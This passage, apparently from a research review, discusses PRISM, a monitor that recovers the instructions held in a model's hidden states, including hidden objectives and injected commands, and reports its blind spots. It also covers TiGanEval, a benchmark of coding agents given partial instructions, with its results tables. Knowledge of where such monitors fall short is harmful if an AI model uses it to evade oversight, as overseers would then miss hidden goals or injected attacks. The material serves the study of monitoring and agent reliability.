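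The low hallucination rate excludes errors in detail, because the judge counts an item as supported if the prompt contains a constraint of the same type. A list that gives a limit of 500 words when the user asked for 50 would lose coverage but would not count as a hallucination. With a second judge, which was not used in training, the hallucination rate was 5.1% and coverage was 73.5%.

### Instructions present and instructions followed

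PRISM's largest limitation as a monitor is that its labels record what the prompt told the model to do, not what the model did. This made no difference in the tests with hidden objectives and injected commands, because the researchers kept only prompts where the model followed the hidden or injected instruction.

In preliminary tests on two other benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B refused all 1,500 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and carried out only 9 of 300 from DeceptionBench. PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions in WildJailbreak and 87.1% of those in DeceptionBench. An operator who relied on the lists would get much the same alarm whether an attack had succeeded or failed.

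Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose labelling each instruction as followed, refused or ignored. A strict test could run the same prompt many times and compare the runs in which the model obeyed an injected command with those in which it did not. Since the prompt would be identical, any difference between the lists would have to come from what the model went on to do. Even then, PRISM might only be reading the response. Only intervening on the states could show that a recovered instruction was steering the model.

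The tests were also easier than many real uses. Prompts had about 1,000 tokens and usually five to seven instructions, whereas an agent may work for hours with instructions scattered across files, messages and tool output. Average coverage was lower on two other target models, at 70.9% and 61.7%.

### When the instruction leaves out what the user needs

An agent can follow its instruction exactly and still fail the user, because users often leave out things they need. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

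In 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, 56% of the first instructions left out something that later turned out to be necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval to measure whether agents make such inferences. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all five. Each task has a full instruction, which states all five requirements, and a partial one, which states at most two and, in 39% of tasks, none. The agent can work out the missing requirements from the code and records or by running experiments.

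After a failed submission, a simulated user reports a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in all. The table gives success rates in percent for the eight models the paper calls frontier models, none of them from Anthropic or Google. The "literal" agents were told to treat the partial instruction as complete, while the others were told to treat it as evidence of what the user needs.

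| Model | Full instruction | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four submissions | Partial and literal, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 18.8 |
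| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 9.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 |

Success on the first submission was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The models could do most of the work when given the full instruction, so the drop comes mainly from failing to find out what the task required.

The all-or-nothing rule makes the loss look larger than it is. GPT-5.6-Sol met 88.8% of the individual requirements with the full instruction and 48.8% with the partial one. If its success on each requirement were independent of the others, its chance of meeting all five would fall from 55% to 3%. Across the eight models, the share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 percentage points, which is still a large loss. The results don't show how well a skilled engineer would do with the same partial instructions.

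On the first submission, agents told to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than the literal agents did. Writing a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested this way. Feedback helped, but agents often repaired the reported symptom without fixing its cause. They fixed 45% of reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after that.

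These results show a limit to what better grounding could achieve. An agent whose states represented the shop owner's sentence perfectly, and whose actions depended on it in the right way, would still charge customers twice. PRISM might not reveal the problem either, because a list of the owner's instructions would be complete without mentioning duplicate charges.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by all 12 models they tested, including four smaller ones, and attributed 72 of them to poor use of the available evidence. In 21 of these 72, the agent ran the project and received output showing that a requirement was not met, but made no correction in any of its four submissions. The evidence was therefore in the agent's input, and so in its hidden states. A probe for the unmet requirement could help show whether the agent recognized the problem but failed to act on it, or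 never connected the output with the task.
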